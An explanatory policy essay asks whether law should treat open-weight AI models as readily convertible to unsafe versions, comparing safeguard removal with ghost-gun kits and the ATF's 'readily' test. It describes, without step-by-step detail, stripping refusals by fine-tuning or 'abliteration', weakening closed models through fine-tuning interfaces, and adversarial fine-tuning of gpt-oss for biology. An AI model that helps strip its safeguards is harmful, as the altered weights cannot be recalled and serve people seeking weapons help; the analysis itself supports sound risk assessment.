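# Should Regulation Treat Open AI Models as Readily Convertible to Unsafe Versions?

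## What does it mean to call an open model readily convertible?

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. Developers usually train these models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help making explosives, before publishing them. Other people then remove the refusals and often republish the altered model for anyone to use. According to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists over 6,000 models that people have altered with one popular removal technique, up from about 600 in 2024.

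A regulator therefore has to choose between judging the model as its developer published it, refusals included, and judging it as what others can easily turn it into. American firearms law settled a similar question. The Gun Control Act of 1968 (GCA), which imposes licences, serial numbers, sales records and background checks on the gun trade, covers weapons that "may readily be converted" to fire as well as weapons that already do.

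Calling an open-weight model readily convertible means claiming that someone can use little money, computing, time and skill to produce a version that no longer refuses harmful requests and keeps most of the model's abilities. Such a version is a converted model. The model's removal cost is the smallest amount of these resources known to be enough to produce one.

### Weights, safeguards and fine-tuning

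A language model takes in text and produces text in reply. Its replies depend on a very long list of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training the model on an enormous number of examples. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, explained in a 2024 report on open models that the weights encode what a model has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

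The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, estimates that building a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning a finished model, which means training it further on a comparatively small set of examples, costs far less. People fine-tune models for many ordinary reasons, such as adapting them to a minority language or to drafting medical notes.

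Safeguards are the measures a developer builds into a model to stop it from helping with harmful tasks. The main one is training the model to refuse. A developer can also filter the training data so that the model learns less about dangerous pathogens, for example. Companies that run models on their own servers add protections around the model, such as software that screens what users type and what the model answers. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that these outer protections do not carry over to open-weight models, because a malicious user can run the model directly instead of going through a company's servers.

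The protections that remain are mostly inside the weights. Developers teach a model to refuse by adjusting its weights, so anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews a series of experiments and concludes that refusal behaviour taught by fine-tuning is shallow and can be reversed with few resources once the weights are available. This can be done through further fine-tuning or through "abliteration", the technique behind the 6,000 models, which alters the weights to remove the model's capacity to refuse.

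Adam Hadley, who runs the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, reported in CTC Sentinel (2026) that his team put terrorism-related requests to 27 models and that 57 percent of the responses were full refusals. Third parties had stripped two of the models of their safety training and posted them on mainstream download sites. One of these complied with 89 percent of the requests and the other with all of them. Two models is a tiny sample, and the requests were single questions with no follow-up, but the people who downloaded these versions did not have to remove the safety training themselves. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) similarly reports that altered models in general are within reach of people with little technical expertise.

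### Models behind a company's servers

A closed model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, stays on machines that its developer controls. Users send text to the model and get text back. The developer can see who is using the model and for what, and can change it quickly or withdraw it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a range from closed to open, starting with models that no outsider can use, moving through chat applications and programming interfaces, and ending with models whose weights, code and data are all public. At one level in between, some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through the company's own interface without giving them the weights, which complicates the distinction between closed and open.

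*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) builds an objection on that rung. Researchers have used such interfaces to weaken the refusals of closed commercial models with as few as ten training examples. If fine-tuning breaks safeguards wherever a company offers it, then restricting open weights deals with one route and leaves the underlying weakness alone. The premise is right, and it means that "convertible" isn't a property of open models only. (Users can also talk closed models round with cleverly worded prompts, no fine-tuning needed.)

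The conclusion seems to go too far, though. *MAIAM* accepts that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models, but adds that doing so to an open model is far cheaper and that nobody can reverse it. When a customer fine-tunes a closed model, the altered copy stays on the company's servers, where the company can switch it off. A developer can't do that once somebody has downloaded an open model and fine-tuned their own copy.

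### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, published when the models were released in August 2025, states that determined attackers could fine-tune away the models' refusals after release, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add protections or revoke access.

An open model is hard to recall after release because its files are easy to copy. Hugging Face can delete a model from its site, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but this doesn't remove copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. Some releases never pass through a single site. NTIA gives the example of the French company Mistral, which released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no one party controls. A developer can also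 publish a corrected version, but users don't have to switch, and a user who wants the old flaws has good reason to keep the old version.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that any action a developer or regulator wants to take on an open model should come before its release. This affects which version of the model a regulator should judge, because the pre-release assessment has to anticipate what other people will later do to the weights. The developer of a closed model can instead watch how people misuse it and tighten the safeguards after release.

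Developers have often skipped that step. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, observes that developers of recent open-weight models estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe prompts. The study calls this a "key flaw" because it measures only the released version. Its results show that such a measurement can give a regulator very little information about what the weights contain. On one written test of biological knowledge relevant to weapons, the released gpt-oss model scored zero because it declined to answer. After the researchers trained the refusals away and trained the model further in biology, with web browsing, it scored above the human experts.

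### The same choice in firearms law

The gap between a product as sold and as finished became an issue for guns well before it did for AI models. The duties in the Gun Control Act (GCA) attach to a "firearm", so a seller whose product isn't one escapes them. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) recounts that companies began selling kits of parts that a buyer could assemble at home. Some argued that the kits weren't firearms, so they didn't need a licence, background checks, records or serial numbers. One company, Polymer80, sold an unfinished pistol frame, the main structural part of the gun. US law treats a frame as a firearm in itself, but Polymer80's differed from a finished one mainly by some plastic tabs and a few undrilled holes. The government's lawyer told the Court that sellers had advertised their products as "ridiculously easy to assemble and dummy-proof".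 Police forces sent about 1,600 of the resulting untraceable guns for tracing in 2017, and by 2021 the yearly figure had passed 19,000. The federal agency that classifies firearms, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), issued a rule in 2022 that counts some kits and unfinished frames as firearms. In March 2025 the Court held that the GCA allows ATF to regulate at least some of them.

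The parallel with AI models is loose in one important respect. Polymer80 left its product slightly unfinished, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes a finished product with an obstruction added, and has usually put real effort into the obstruction. The GCA contains a closer parallel in the starter gun, a pistol for sporting events that fires blanks because its maker has deliberately blocked the barrel. The Act still names it as a weapon.

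Applying the firearms standard to model weights is an analogy that needs testing before anyone relies on it. Comparisons between guns and open models appear in the policy debate, but they can support different arguments. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) invokes gun bans to answer people who think a ban on dangerous open models would be unenforceable. That argument is about whether a ban would work, while the ready-conversion standard concerns which objects a law covers in the first place.

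### Convertible, dangerous, regulated

Arguments about open models often conflate three questions: whether someone can convert the model, whether the converted model is dangerous, and what the law should require as a result. Answering one doesn't settle the others.

Whether a model is convertible depends on how much effort and money it takes to remove its safeguards, and on how capable the model remains afterward. Hadley notes that removing them from a very large model is uncertain work and can degrade its performance. A model that agrees to everything but has lost much of its ability has hardly been converted. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI reduced gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe prompts to nearly zero, while its scores on a standard science benchmark held up. This suggests that gpt-oss is convertible, but whether it is *readily* convertible depends on the easiest way to do it, and these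 researchers used OpenAI's own training methods.

OpenAI thought the converted gpt-oss posed little or no danger. Besides removing refusals, its researchers tried to make the model as capable as they could in biology and hacking, assuming a skilled adversary with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The converted model was still less capable overall than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had placed below its "High" danger level. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. The converted gpt-oss was at most slightly more capable in biology than open-weight models already available. OpenAI had an interest in reaching this conclusion because it wanted to release the model, and it did not give the rival open models the same malicious training. Even so, gpt-oss is a fairly clear case of a model that people can convert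 but whose developer had grounds to consider the converted version tolerable.

A model can also be worrying without any conversion. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model. British and American government testers had examined the version running on Moonshot's servers, with its safety training intact, and Hadley reports that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits (working attacks on software flaws). On a simulated 32-step attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American systems. For hacking, at least, a converter would have had little to remove. A rule based only on how hard safeguards are to remove would miss this problem, or would have to treat a missing safeguard as one that takes no effort to remove.

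In October 2026, Moonshot said that it had reduced the offensive hacking capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). If an ability really is missing from the weights, removing the model's refusals won't produce it, though further training might.

"Dangerous" needs a standard as well, and the proposed ones differ widely. OpenAI's threshold concerns novices and biological weapons. Hadley's benchmark tests whether a model gives a would-be terrorist more than a competent web search would, and by that measure 15 of the 27 models produced at least one worrying answer about explosives or about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Others, including NTIA, prefer to assess marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what closed models and existing technologies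 already pose. This sensibly avoids blaming a model for information that is in any library, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of releases, each adding an acceptable amount of risk, can add up to a large one.

The answer also goes out of date. That report put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, and found that the gap had narrowed since its previous edition in January 2025. A 2025 finding that a converted model is harmless is therefore weak evidence about 2026 models, even if their safeguards are just as hard to remove.

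The remaining question is what duties should follow from the classification. Under the GCA, a kit that counts as a firearm remains a lawful product, but its commercial seller needs a licence, has to mark it and record the sale, and has to run a background check on a private buyer. A law that classed some open-weight models as readily convertible could likewise impose fairly mild duties, such as testing a converted version before release and reporting what it can do, or it could impose severe ones.

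The existing proposals fall along that range. NTIA concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government build its capacity to monitor them. Hadley wants developers to test how well a model's refusals survive tampering before they publish it, and wants obligations on companies that run open models for customers. MacCarthy would put open models through the same government review as closed ones and ban those that fail. All of them accept that users can remove safeguards from open models. MacCarthy is arguing against people who conclude from this that requiring safeguards on open models is pointless. Their argument leaves out how dangerous the model is, and so does the argument that an open model should be illegal merely because someone can convert it.

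Converted models also have lawful uses, and some people who remove safeguards have no wish to hurt anybody. This is a reason not to let the label "readily convertible" alone determine what legal duties apply. NPR's report mentions cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed one popular removal tool, objects to a handful of companies deciding what a model may output.

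It is also not obvious who should carry the duties. In the gun trade, they fall mainly on whoever makes, imports or sells the object. An open-weight model passes from the developer to a stranger who removes its safeguards, then perhaps to a website that hosts the modified version, and then to the user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds it unclear which of them should be responsible for the harm.

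## How does American law regulate a gun that cannot yet fire?

The Gun Control Act defines "firearm" in the U.S. Code's *§ 921. Definitions*. The definition covers certain weapons, their frames or receivers, silencers, and "destructive devices" such as bombs and grenades. It excludes antiques.

A weapon falls under the first branch if it "will or is designed to or may readily be converted to" fire a projectile by means of an explosive. A working gun counts because it will fire, and a broken one usually counts because its maker designed it to fire. Under the conversion wording, an object that doesn't fire and wasn't designed to fire also counts if it is easy enough to convert.

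In 2012 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, repeated its earlier view that the definition of a firearm depends on what a weapon is designed to do, even if the weapon didn't work at the time of the crime. The defendant, Davis, had conceded that his inoperable pistol was a firearm. In a 2018 case before the same court, prosecutors had charged a defendant, Hardin, over a pistol with a broken trigger and numerous missing parts. The trial judge granted their request to keep the gun's condition from the jury as irrelevant, but accepted that a gun's condition could sometimes be evidence of its design.

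The judges in Davis's case said their ruling might not cover a gun whose design had been fundamentally altered, such as a theatrical prop made by filling the barrel with lead. The answer would depend on the facts. An open-weight model with refusal training is closer to the prop than to the broken pistol, so the definition's wording about conversion matters most for such a model.

An object can also lose an exemption because it is easy to convert. The GCA exempts certain muzzle-loading guns made for black powder as antiques, unless someone can readily convert them to modern ammunition by replacing a few parts.

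### Frames, machine guns and destructive devices

Congress used different words for different objects, and much of the later litigation turned on the differences.

The GCA covers a gun's frame (called a receiver on guns other than handguns) even when a company sells it separately. A 1938 statute had covered "any part or parts" of a gun. In 1968 Congress narrowed this to the frame or receiver and included no wording about conversion in that part of the definition. Congress left open whether an unfinished frame counts.

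The National Firearms Act (NFA), the 1934 law that imposes stricter controls on machine guns and certain other weapons, has its own definitions in the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code § 5845*. A machine gun is a weapon that "shoots, is designed to shoot, or can be readily restored to shoot" automatically, meaning more than one shot for each pull of the trigger. To restore something is to return it to an earlier condition, whereas to convert it is to turn it into something it may never have been. On its ordinary meaning, then, "restored" suits a disabled machine gun better than a rifle that never fired automatically. (Safeguard removal could fit either verb, since developers usually add refusal training to a model that didn't have it before.)

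The NFA also covers the means of conversion. A part counts as a machine gun if its maker designed and intended it solely for converting a weapon into one. So does a set of parts from which someone could assemble a machine gun, if one person possesses or controls them all. A similar AI law would cover tools for removing safeguards as well as the models themselves.

The two Acts define destructive devices in nearly the same words. A weapon with a bore of more than half an inch counts if someone can readily convert it to fire, with exceptions that include sporting shotguns. A collection of parts counts if they are "designed or intended" for converting something into a destructive device and someone can readily assemble one from them.

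| Object | Statute | What counts besides a working item |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gun | GCA | A weapon "designed to" fire, or one that "may readily be converted" |
| Frame or receiver | GCA | No wording on conversion |
| Silencer | GCA | Parts meant for assembling one |
| Machine gun | NFA | A weapon that "can be readily restored", and certain conversion parts |
| Destructive device | Both | Large-bore weapons "readily converted", and parts "readily assembled" |

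Neither statute defines "readily" or sets a time limit in minutes. Enforcement of the NFA is also somewhat unsettled. In August 2026 the Justice Department let a Texas ruling limiting that enforcement take effect, as Deese reported in *DOJ letting Texas gun ruling take effect leaves 2A activists hopeful* (2026).

### How the 2022 rule reached the Supreme Court

For most of the GCA's history, few people could make a reliable gun at home, so the status of a gun in pieces mattered little in practice. Kits then let many more people build one. Police forces sent about twelve times as many untraceable guns for tracing in 2021 as in 2017, and the government told the U.S. Supreme Court that its efforts to trace their owners had been "almost entirely futile". Some of the rise could be because police became more consistent about submitting the guns they recovered, but that alone is unlikely to explain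 such a large increase in four years.

The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) explains that licensed businesses must put serial numbers on guns, but people may build unmarked guns for their own use. ATF had treated some unfinished frames and receivers, often sold as "80%" receivers, as too incomplete for the Gun Control Act to cover. A company could therefore sell nearly everything needed to build a pistol, and neither the company nor the buyer would have to add a serial number.

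ATF's 2022 rule closed most of this gap. It counts a kit as a firearm if the kit is designed to become a working gun or can readily be made into one, and ATF judges "readily" by factors including time, expertise and equipment. The rule also counts a "partially complete, disassembled, or nonfunctional" part as a frame or receiver if it meets the same test. The rule covers an object only if it is clearly identifiable as an unfinished part of a weapon, so raw material such as an unmachined block of metal doesn't count.

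Gun manufacturers and home gunsmiths sued before the rule took effect. A federal judge in Texas threw the rule out, and the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for that region, largely agreed. It held that the GCA does not cover any kit, however complete or easy to assemble, or any unfinished frame. In March 2025, in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, the Supreme Court reversed that decision 7–2.

The plaintiffs had brought a facial challenge, which attacks a rule as written, for every product at once. In an "as-applied" challenge, a company argues only that the rule can't lawfully cover its own product. The government argued that a facial challenge fails if the rule is lawful in some cases, even if unlawful in others. The Court assumed this was correct because the plaintiffs didn't dispute it. To uphold the rule, the Court needed to find only one kit and one unfinished frame that the GCA covers.

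Both dissenting justices objected to this test. Justice Clarence Thomas imagined a statute that defines a motorcycle as a two-wheeled motor vehicle with pedals, and an agency that adds "any motorized vehicle" to the definition. The agency's definition is obviously wrong, but it would pass the test because some motorized vehicles are motorcycles. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting separately, feared that such challenges would almost always fail under the test, but said he would have joined the majority if he had been satisfied that the test was correct. The majority replied that nobody had argued the point in the lower courts and left it for another case.

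Seven justices agreed that the GCA covers some objects that can't yet fire, and they explained why with two very easy examples. The decision is therefore narrower than the headline "Court upholds ghost gun rule" suggests.

### When is a box of parts a weapon?

Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, found two requirements in the first branch of the definition. The object must be a "weapon", and it must be able to fire, be designed to fire or be readily convertible to do so. People sometimes skip the first requirement when they borrow the standard. A toy gun falls outside the GCA, as does an industrial tool that expels a projectile with an explosive charge, because neither is an instrument of combat. Ease of conversion matters only for weapons, and it isn't clear what the equivalent of the weapon requirement would be for a general-purpose AI model.

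The example was Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit, which contained every component of a semi-automatic pistol. The finished pistol is plainly a weapon, but the plaintiffs said the box of parts is not.

The majority first relied on ordinary speech. "Weapon" is an artifact noun, a word for something people make, and such words usually describe things by their intended function. People often use them for unfinished objects whose function is obvious. A writer asks a friend to read her novel while it is still a manuscript, and someone who comes home from IKEA with a flat box says he has bought a table. People still call a rifle a weapon when its owner has taken it apart for cleaning. The majority thought the kit was a weapon in the same way, and that its name left little doubt about its purpose.

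Gorsuch then turned to the text of the Act, which refers to "any weapon (including a starter gun)" and so treats a starter gun as a weapon even before anyone converts it to fire. Besides weapons that fire, the definition covers those that are designed to fire or can readily be converted to do so, and this would add little if only a working gun could be a weapon.

Thomas found the appeal to everyday speech unconvincing, because people write statutes more carefully than they talk about furniture. He also distinguished a kit, whose frame is unfinished, from a disassembled rifle, which has a working frame or receiver and needs only assembly. A starter gun normally has a working frame too. He considered it an oddity that Congress had chosen to add by name, and thought courts could infer nothing from it about other objects.

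The majority answered that the Act does not require a working frame. It said the Act would surely cover a gun that is complete except for one easily added screw in its frame. This seems right, but the missing screw is a much easier case than the hard ones. The artifact-noun argument also depends heavily on an object having one obvious purpose. It works for a box labelled "Buy Build Shoot" but would be much weaker for parts with several uses.

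### The starter gun as a yardstick

After deciding that the kit was a weapon, the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether someone could "readily" convert it. The justices reasoned by elimination from the starter gun and did not rely on a dictionary definition or set a time limit.

Congress named the starter gun as an example of a firearm, so a starter gun must meet the definition in some way. Its blocked barrel generally keeps it from firing a bullet, and it isn't designed to fire one, so it must qualify because someone can readily convert it. The work needed to convert a starter gun must therefore count as ready conversion, and so must any conversion that is no harder.

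To decide how much work a conversion may involve, the Court relied on an earlier criminal case, *U.S. v. Mullins* (2006), in which Judge Colloton wrote for the Eighth Circuit. In October 2002, a student minister found Ben Mullins in the kitchen of a church in Springfield, Missouri. When the police arrived, witnesses saw Mullins take a starter gun from behind his back and slide it onto a chair under a table. Mullins had a felony conviction, so possessing the starter gun was a federal crime if it counted as a firearm. The jury convicted him, and the trial judge sentenced him to 20 years.

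Richard Vasquez, an ATF firearms officer, testified that a person with no special knowledge could convert the gun in "easily less than an hour", and that he could do it himself in minutes. Mullins argued that this wasn't enough evidence, but the appeals court upheld the conviction. The prosecutor also suggested that the starter gun might count as a firearm without conversion, since firing a blank expels some residue, but the appeals court didn't need to decide that.

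This is a rather weak basis for a national standard. Vasquez based his opinion on looking at the gun, and nobody had timed a beginner converting it. He had converted two starter guns himself and instructed the conversion of two others, and Mullins's own expert agreed that looking was a proper method. But the appeals court was deciding only whether the jury had enough evidence to convict, and it did not hold that an hour is the limit.

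The evidence about the Polymer80 kit was more direct. In an ATF test, a person who had never seen the kit made a gun from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and instructions from public YouTube videos. This was one test of one person, and a clumsier builder would have taken longer, but 21 minutes was short enough that this did not matter much. The majority found that the kit needed no more time, effort, expertise or specialized equipment than a starter gun, so if the starter gun counted as readily convertible, the kit did too.

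The law covers a kit that is as easy to finish as a starter gun is to convert. It may also cover a kit that is harder to finish, such as one that takes three hours, or one that takes 30 minutes but needs a machinist. A regulator who wanted to use a similar comparison for open-weight models would first need an agreed example of a convertible model. Congress supplied the example in the GCA.

### Unfinished frames and the AR-15

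The majority found unfinished frames a harder question because Congress wrote nothing about conversion into the provision on frames. The majority's example was Polymer80's unfinished pistol frame, which a novice could complete within minutes using common tools.

The majority treated "frame" as another artifact noun and then looked at how Congress used the word elsewhere in the Act. Manufacturers must put a serial number on a weapon's frame or receiver. This requirement covers some unfinished weapons, as well as silencers, which have no frame in the usual sense. "Frame or receiver" in that provision must therefore include some unfinished and unusual items, and the majority saw no reason to read the phrase differently a few sections earlier. It added that ATF had for decades classed some unfinished frames as firearms, and that the plaintiffs said they did not object to the practice.

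Thomas's best argument starts from the meaning of "convert", which is to change a thing into something else. An object that somebody still has to convert into a frame is therefore not yet a frame. He argued that Congress knew how to cover such objects, because it put conversion or assembly wording into the provisions on weapons, silencers and destructive devices but left it out for frames. ATF itself had argued in a January 2021 court filing that an unfinished frame is not a firearm merely because someone can readily convert it.

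ATF long judged an unfinished part by how complete it was compared with a finished one. Under the 2022 rule, it also considers how easily someone could finish the part. More complete parts are usually easier to finish, although a nearly complete part may need a rare machine and a crude one only ten minutes with a common tool. Developers publish open-weight models complete, so only the test of ease is of much use for them.

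Thomas then applied the rule's logic to the AR-15, a very popular semi-automatic rifle, which fires once per trigger pull. The NFA treats the receiver of a machine gun as a machine gun, and ATF's regulations give "frame or receiver" the same meaning under both Acts. People can convert an AR-15 to fire automatically with relative ease. Thomas argued that if a receiver counts as whatever someone can readily turn it into, then an AR-15's receiver is a machine-gun receiver and its owner is committing a serious crime. Judge Andrew Oldham had warned in the Fifth Circuit that this reasoning would turn millions of Americans into "felons-in-waiting."

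The majority called these fears misplaced. The government had told the Court that AR-15 receivers do not count as machine-gun receivers, and ATF had never suggested that they did. Congress passed the GCA and the NFA at different times, in different words and to address different problems, so a reading of one doesn't carry over to the other.

This is probably sound as a prediction, but the government's assurance is a weak safeguard on its own because agencies change their positions, as ATF had just done on unfinished frames. The NFA's wording may offer a firmer answer, though the majority didn't spell it out. An ordinary AR-15 has never fired automatically, so it is hard to see how anyone could "restore" it to automatic fire. Thomas's example still raises a fair concern about any conversion standard. A test based only on how easy the change is can cover a product that millions of people own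 and that most of them will never alter.

Thomas would also have applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. He pointed to a 1992 case about a company that sold a pistol with a kit for turning it into a short-barrelled rifle, which the NFA restricts. Several justices ruled for the company because they found the statute ambiguous. The majority in *VanDerStok* thought lenity did not apply, because the text and structure of the GCA were clear enough to decide the case.

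Thomas accepted that Congress could have given ATF authority over any object that someone can readily convert into a gun. He objected to an agency adding that idea to a provision where Congress had left it out. Most of his argument would therefore not apply to a legislature that wrote a conversion standard for AI models into the statute.

### The cases the Court did not decide

Gorsuch acknowledged that his reasoning runs into the problem of the heap. If you remove grains from a heap of sand one at a time, at some point there is no heap, though no single grain makes the difference. The same problem arises in deciding when a few lines become a novel or a pile of logs becomes a table. At some point a kit is so incomplete or so laborious to finish that it is no longer a readily convertible weapon, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to say where. Kits at the far end lack essential parts and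 take specialized expertise, uncommon equipment and a great deal of time to complete. Sellers and courts will argue about the products that fall between those kits and the Polymer80 kit.

The Court also left open how much weight ATF may give to items sold with an unfinished frame, such as instructions and jigs (templates that guide the user's tools). Thomas reproduced two ATF pictures of unfinished receivers in the same condition. Under the 2022 rule, the one that came with a jig and drill bits was a firearm and the other wasn't. He found it absurd that an accessory could change what a piece of metal is. The majority replied that if this was a problem at all, it was "one for another day".

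Thomas has a point if the question is what the object is, but a jig is obviously relevant if the question is how easily someone can finish it. Instructions are relevant too, even if the seller had nothing to do with them; the person in ATF's 21-minute test relied on public videos. The issue is sharper for open-weight models, because strangers often publish the tools for removing safeguards and the developer has no control over those tools.

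The justices disagree about the scope of the decision. Alito insisted that the Court had approved the rule only for a nearly assembled kit and a nearly complete frame. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who joined the majority, told readers to rely on the majority's opinion rather than on a dissenter's account of it. Alito is right that the two Polymer80 products are the only unfinished products on which the Court ruled in any detail, but the Court's reasoning would also cover another kit that is just as quick and easy to finish.

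The case concerned ATF's authority under the GCA, and the justices did not address the Constitution. In August 2026 a Texas judge declared the rule unconstitutional, according to Reuters' *Biden-era 'ghost guns' restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026), but he blocked its enforcement only for one company and a gun-rights group's members, and only for some of the company's products. ATF may also change the rule. In May 2026, in its *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers*, the agency indicated that it was still conducting a legal review of the frame and receiver provisions and would put any proposed change out for public comment.

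## How much work have courts and the ATF counted as ready conversion?

American courts have counted both two minutes' work and eight hours' work in a machine shop as ready conversion, but one judge refused to count a job that would have taken a master gunsmith more than four hours. In *VanDerStok* the U.S. Supreme Court ruled only on very easy conversions. Guidance on harder ones comes from ATF's 2022 definition of "readily" and a few lower-court cases, mostly about machine guns.

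### The eight-factor test

ATF published the definition in the Federal Register (2022), the US government's official journal. A process is ready if it is "fairly or reasonably efficient, quick, and easy", though it need not be the quickest or easiest one possible. ATF then lists the factors it considers relevant:

- time, or how long the work takes
- ease, or how difficult the work is
- expertise, or what knowledge and skills the work requires
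- equipment, or what tools it requires
- parts availability, which covers whether the work needs extra parts and how easily someone can get them
- expense, or how much the work costs
- scope, or how much of the object has to change
- feasibility, or whether the work would damage or destroy the object or make it malfunction

The factors have no weights or cut-offs, and no single factor is decisive. ATF can also consider factors not on the list, because it introduced the list with the word "include". Two officials could therefore agree on every fact about a product and still classify it differently.

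Some of the factors are less obvious than they look. Scope is separate from time, since a quick swap of parts can replace half a gun while one small change can take all day. Expense could mean the price of a single conversion or the price of the workshop where it happens, and the difference can be tens of thousands of dollars. Feasibility excludes work that leaves the owner with a wrecked or dangerous gun. (For AI, the requirement that a converted model keep most of its abilities does the same job.)

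Besides kits and unfinished frames, ATF applies the definition to damaged frames to decide whether they still count as frames. An owner who wants a gun to stop being regulated as a firearm has to damage it so badly that nobody could readily repair it.

ATF took the test's wording and all eight factors almost unchanged from *United States v. One TRW, Model M14*, a 2006 decision about a rifle by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The judges began with a dictionary definition of "readily", which used phrases such as "reasonably fast" and "without much difficulty". They then collected the considerations that earlier courts had mentioned. Seven of the eight factors came up in a single 1980 case, which the government lost. The test is therefore more a checklist of things judges have found relevant than a formula that any court had tried out.

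### The decided cases

When commenters complained that "readily" was vague, ATF replied in the Federal Register that courts had defined the word repeatedly and consistently. It cited *United States v. Catanzaro* (1973), a federal district court case in Connecticut about a sawed-off shotgun, and a 2006 Ninth Circuit decision about a rebuilt M14 rifle. About six weeks before the Ninth Circuit's decision, the Sixth Circuit had ruled on another rifle of the same make and model. Both appeals courts drew on the Eighth Circuit's decision in *United States v. Smith* (1973), about a disabled submachine gun. The government lost one such case, *United States v. Seven Misc. Firearms* (1980), in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., after ATF seized seven guns from the National Rifle Association's museum.

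| Case | Object | Time | Tools and parts | Skill | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Catanzaro* | Shotgun with broken and missing parts | About 1 hour | Parts from another manufacturer's stock | ATF firearms officer | Parts under $15 | Firearm; prosecution went ahead |
| Ninth Circuit, M14 | Rifle rebuilt from machine-gun halves | 45 minutes (ATF); 2 hours (owner's expert) | Ordinary tools, simple welding equipment | Skilled worker | Not stated | Machine gun; owner lost it |
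| Sixth Circuit, M14 | Same model | 45 minutes (ATF); up to 6 hours (owner's expert) | Workshop tools | Estimates came from experts | Not stated | Machine gun; owner lost it |
| *Smith* | Submachine gun with welded barrel | About 8 hours | Properly equipped machine shop | Not stated | Not stated | Machine gun; conviction upheld |
| *Seven Misc. Firearms*, Colt rifle | Disabled prototype | About 3 minutes | Parts from a rare working rifle | Government expert | Not stated | Not a firearm |
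| Same case, T-44-E4 rifle | Disabled experimental model | More than 4 hours | Fully equipped gun shop | Master gunsmith | Shop equipment over $65,000 | Not a firearm |
| Same case, T-48 rifle | Disabled experimental model | At least 30 hours | Fully equipped gun shop | Expert gunsmith | Shop equipment about $65,000 | Not a firearm |
| Same case, two rocket pistols | Pistols with missing parts | 12 hours; 13¾ hours | Gun shop, to make the missing parts | Master gunsmith | Shop equipment $65,000 | Not firearms |

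These cases are not a representative sample. Each reached a judge because ATF thought the object counted and someone disputed that, so the table omits every product that ATF examined and cleared. It also omits some cases the government won more easily. In *United States v. Woodlan*, an appeals court upheld a conviction over a rifle that someone could modify in two minutes. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Dodson* (2013), a defendant argued at sentencing that some of his machine guns weren't readily restorable. The court noted that courts had accepted up to a full day's work with standard machine-shop tools, while restoring the gun in this case had taken 90 minutes.

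The two M14 cases best show how hard it is to measure conversion time, because they produced several estimates for one model of rifle. MK Specialties made the rifles from machine guns that the army had cut in half. An ATF officer reported that the conversion took 45 minutes, and the agency test-fired a converted rifle to check that it worked. In the Ninth Circuit case, the rifle owner's expert was Michael Kelly, who also owned MK Specialties. He accepted the ATF's account but said it omitted a step, which raised the total to about two hours. He later estimated that returning the rifle to its original military specifications would take about five hours. The owner's expert in the Sixth Circuit case estimated two to three hours with hand-made parts, or four to six hours to meet the manufacturer's specifications.

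The owners' experts agree fairly well once the quality of the conversion is taken into account. Getting the rifle to fire automatically took two or three hours, and doing the job properly took about five. The Ninth Circuit held that the cruder result was enough, because the NFA's test is only whether someone can readily make the weapon fire automatically. Anyone measuring how much work it takes to convert an AI model also has to choose a standard, since producing a model that matches the original on every task will take more work than producing one that is merely useful.

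It is also unclear whose skill matters. The Sixth Circuit noted that in 1982 another appeals court had considered a defendant's own experience converting guns. Under that approach, whether a rifle counts as a machine gun could depend on its owner's skill. ATF's definition avoids this by referring to the knowledge the work requires, but it doesn't specify how much is too much. Kelly later raised a related point when he asked the Supreme Court to review his prosecution. The Department of Justice's *Kelly v. United States* brief described the question as whether a judge could rely on expert testimony that a person with relevant technical expertise could readily do the work.

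The evidence on skill has come mostly from a few ATF specialists. Robert Scroggie supplied it in both 1973 cases. Richard Vasquez gave the opinion about a starter gun that helped convict Ben Mullins, and he also wrote the reports on both M14 rifles. An expert can show that a conversion is possible and roughly how long it takes a skilled person, but that is weak evidence of how an ordinary buyer would manage. ATF's test of the Polymer80 kit with a first-time builder was better evidence of that.

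### Why a day in a machine shop was enough

The submachine gun in *Smith* had a barrel welded shut at one end and welded to the receiver. A former owner had registered it as unserviceable. Scroggie testified that the most practical repair would take about one working day in a properly equipped machine shop, and nobody offered other evidence on the point.

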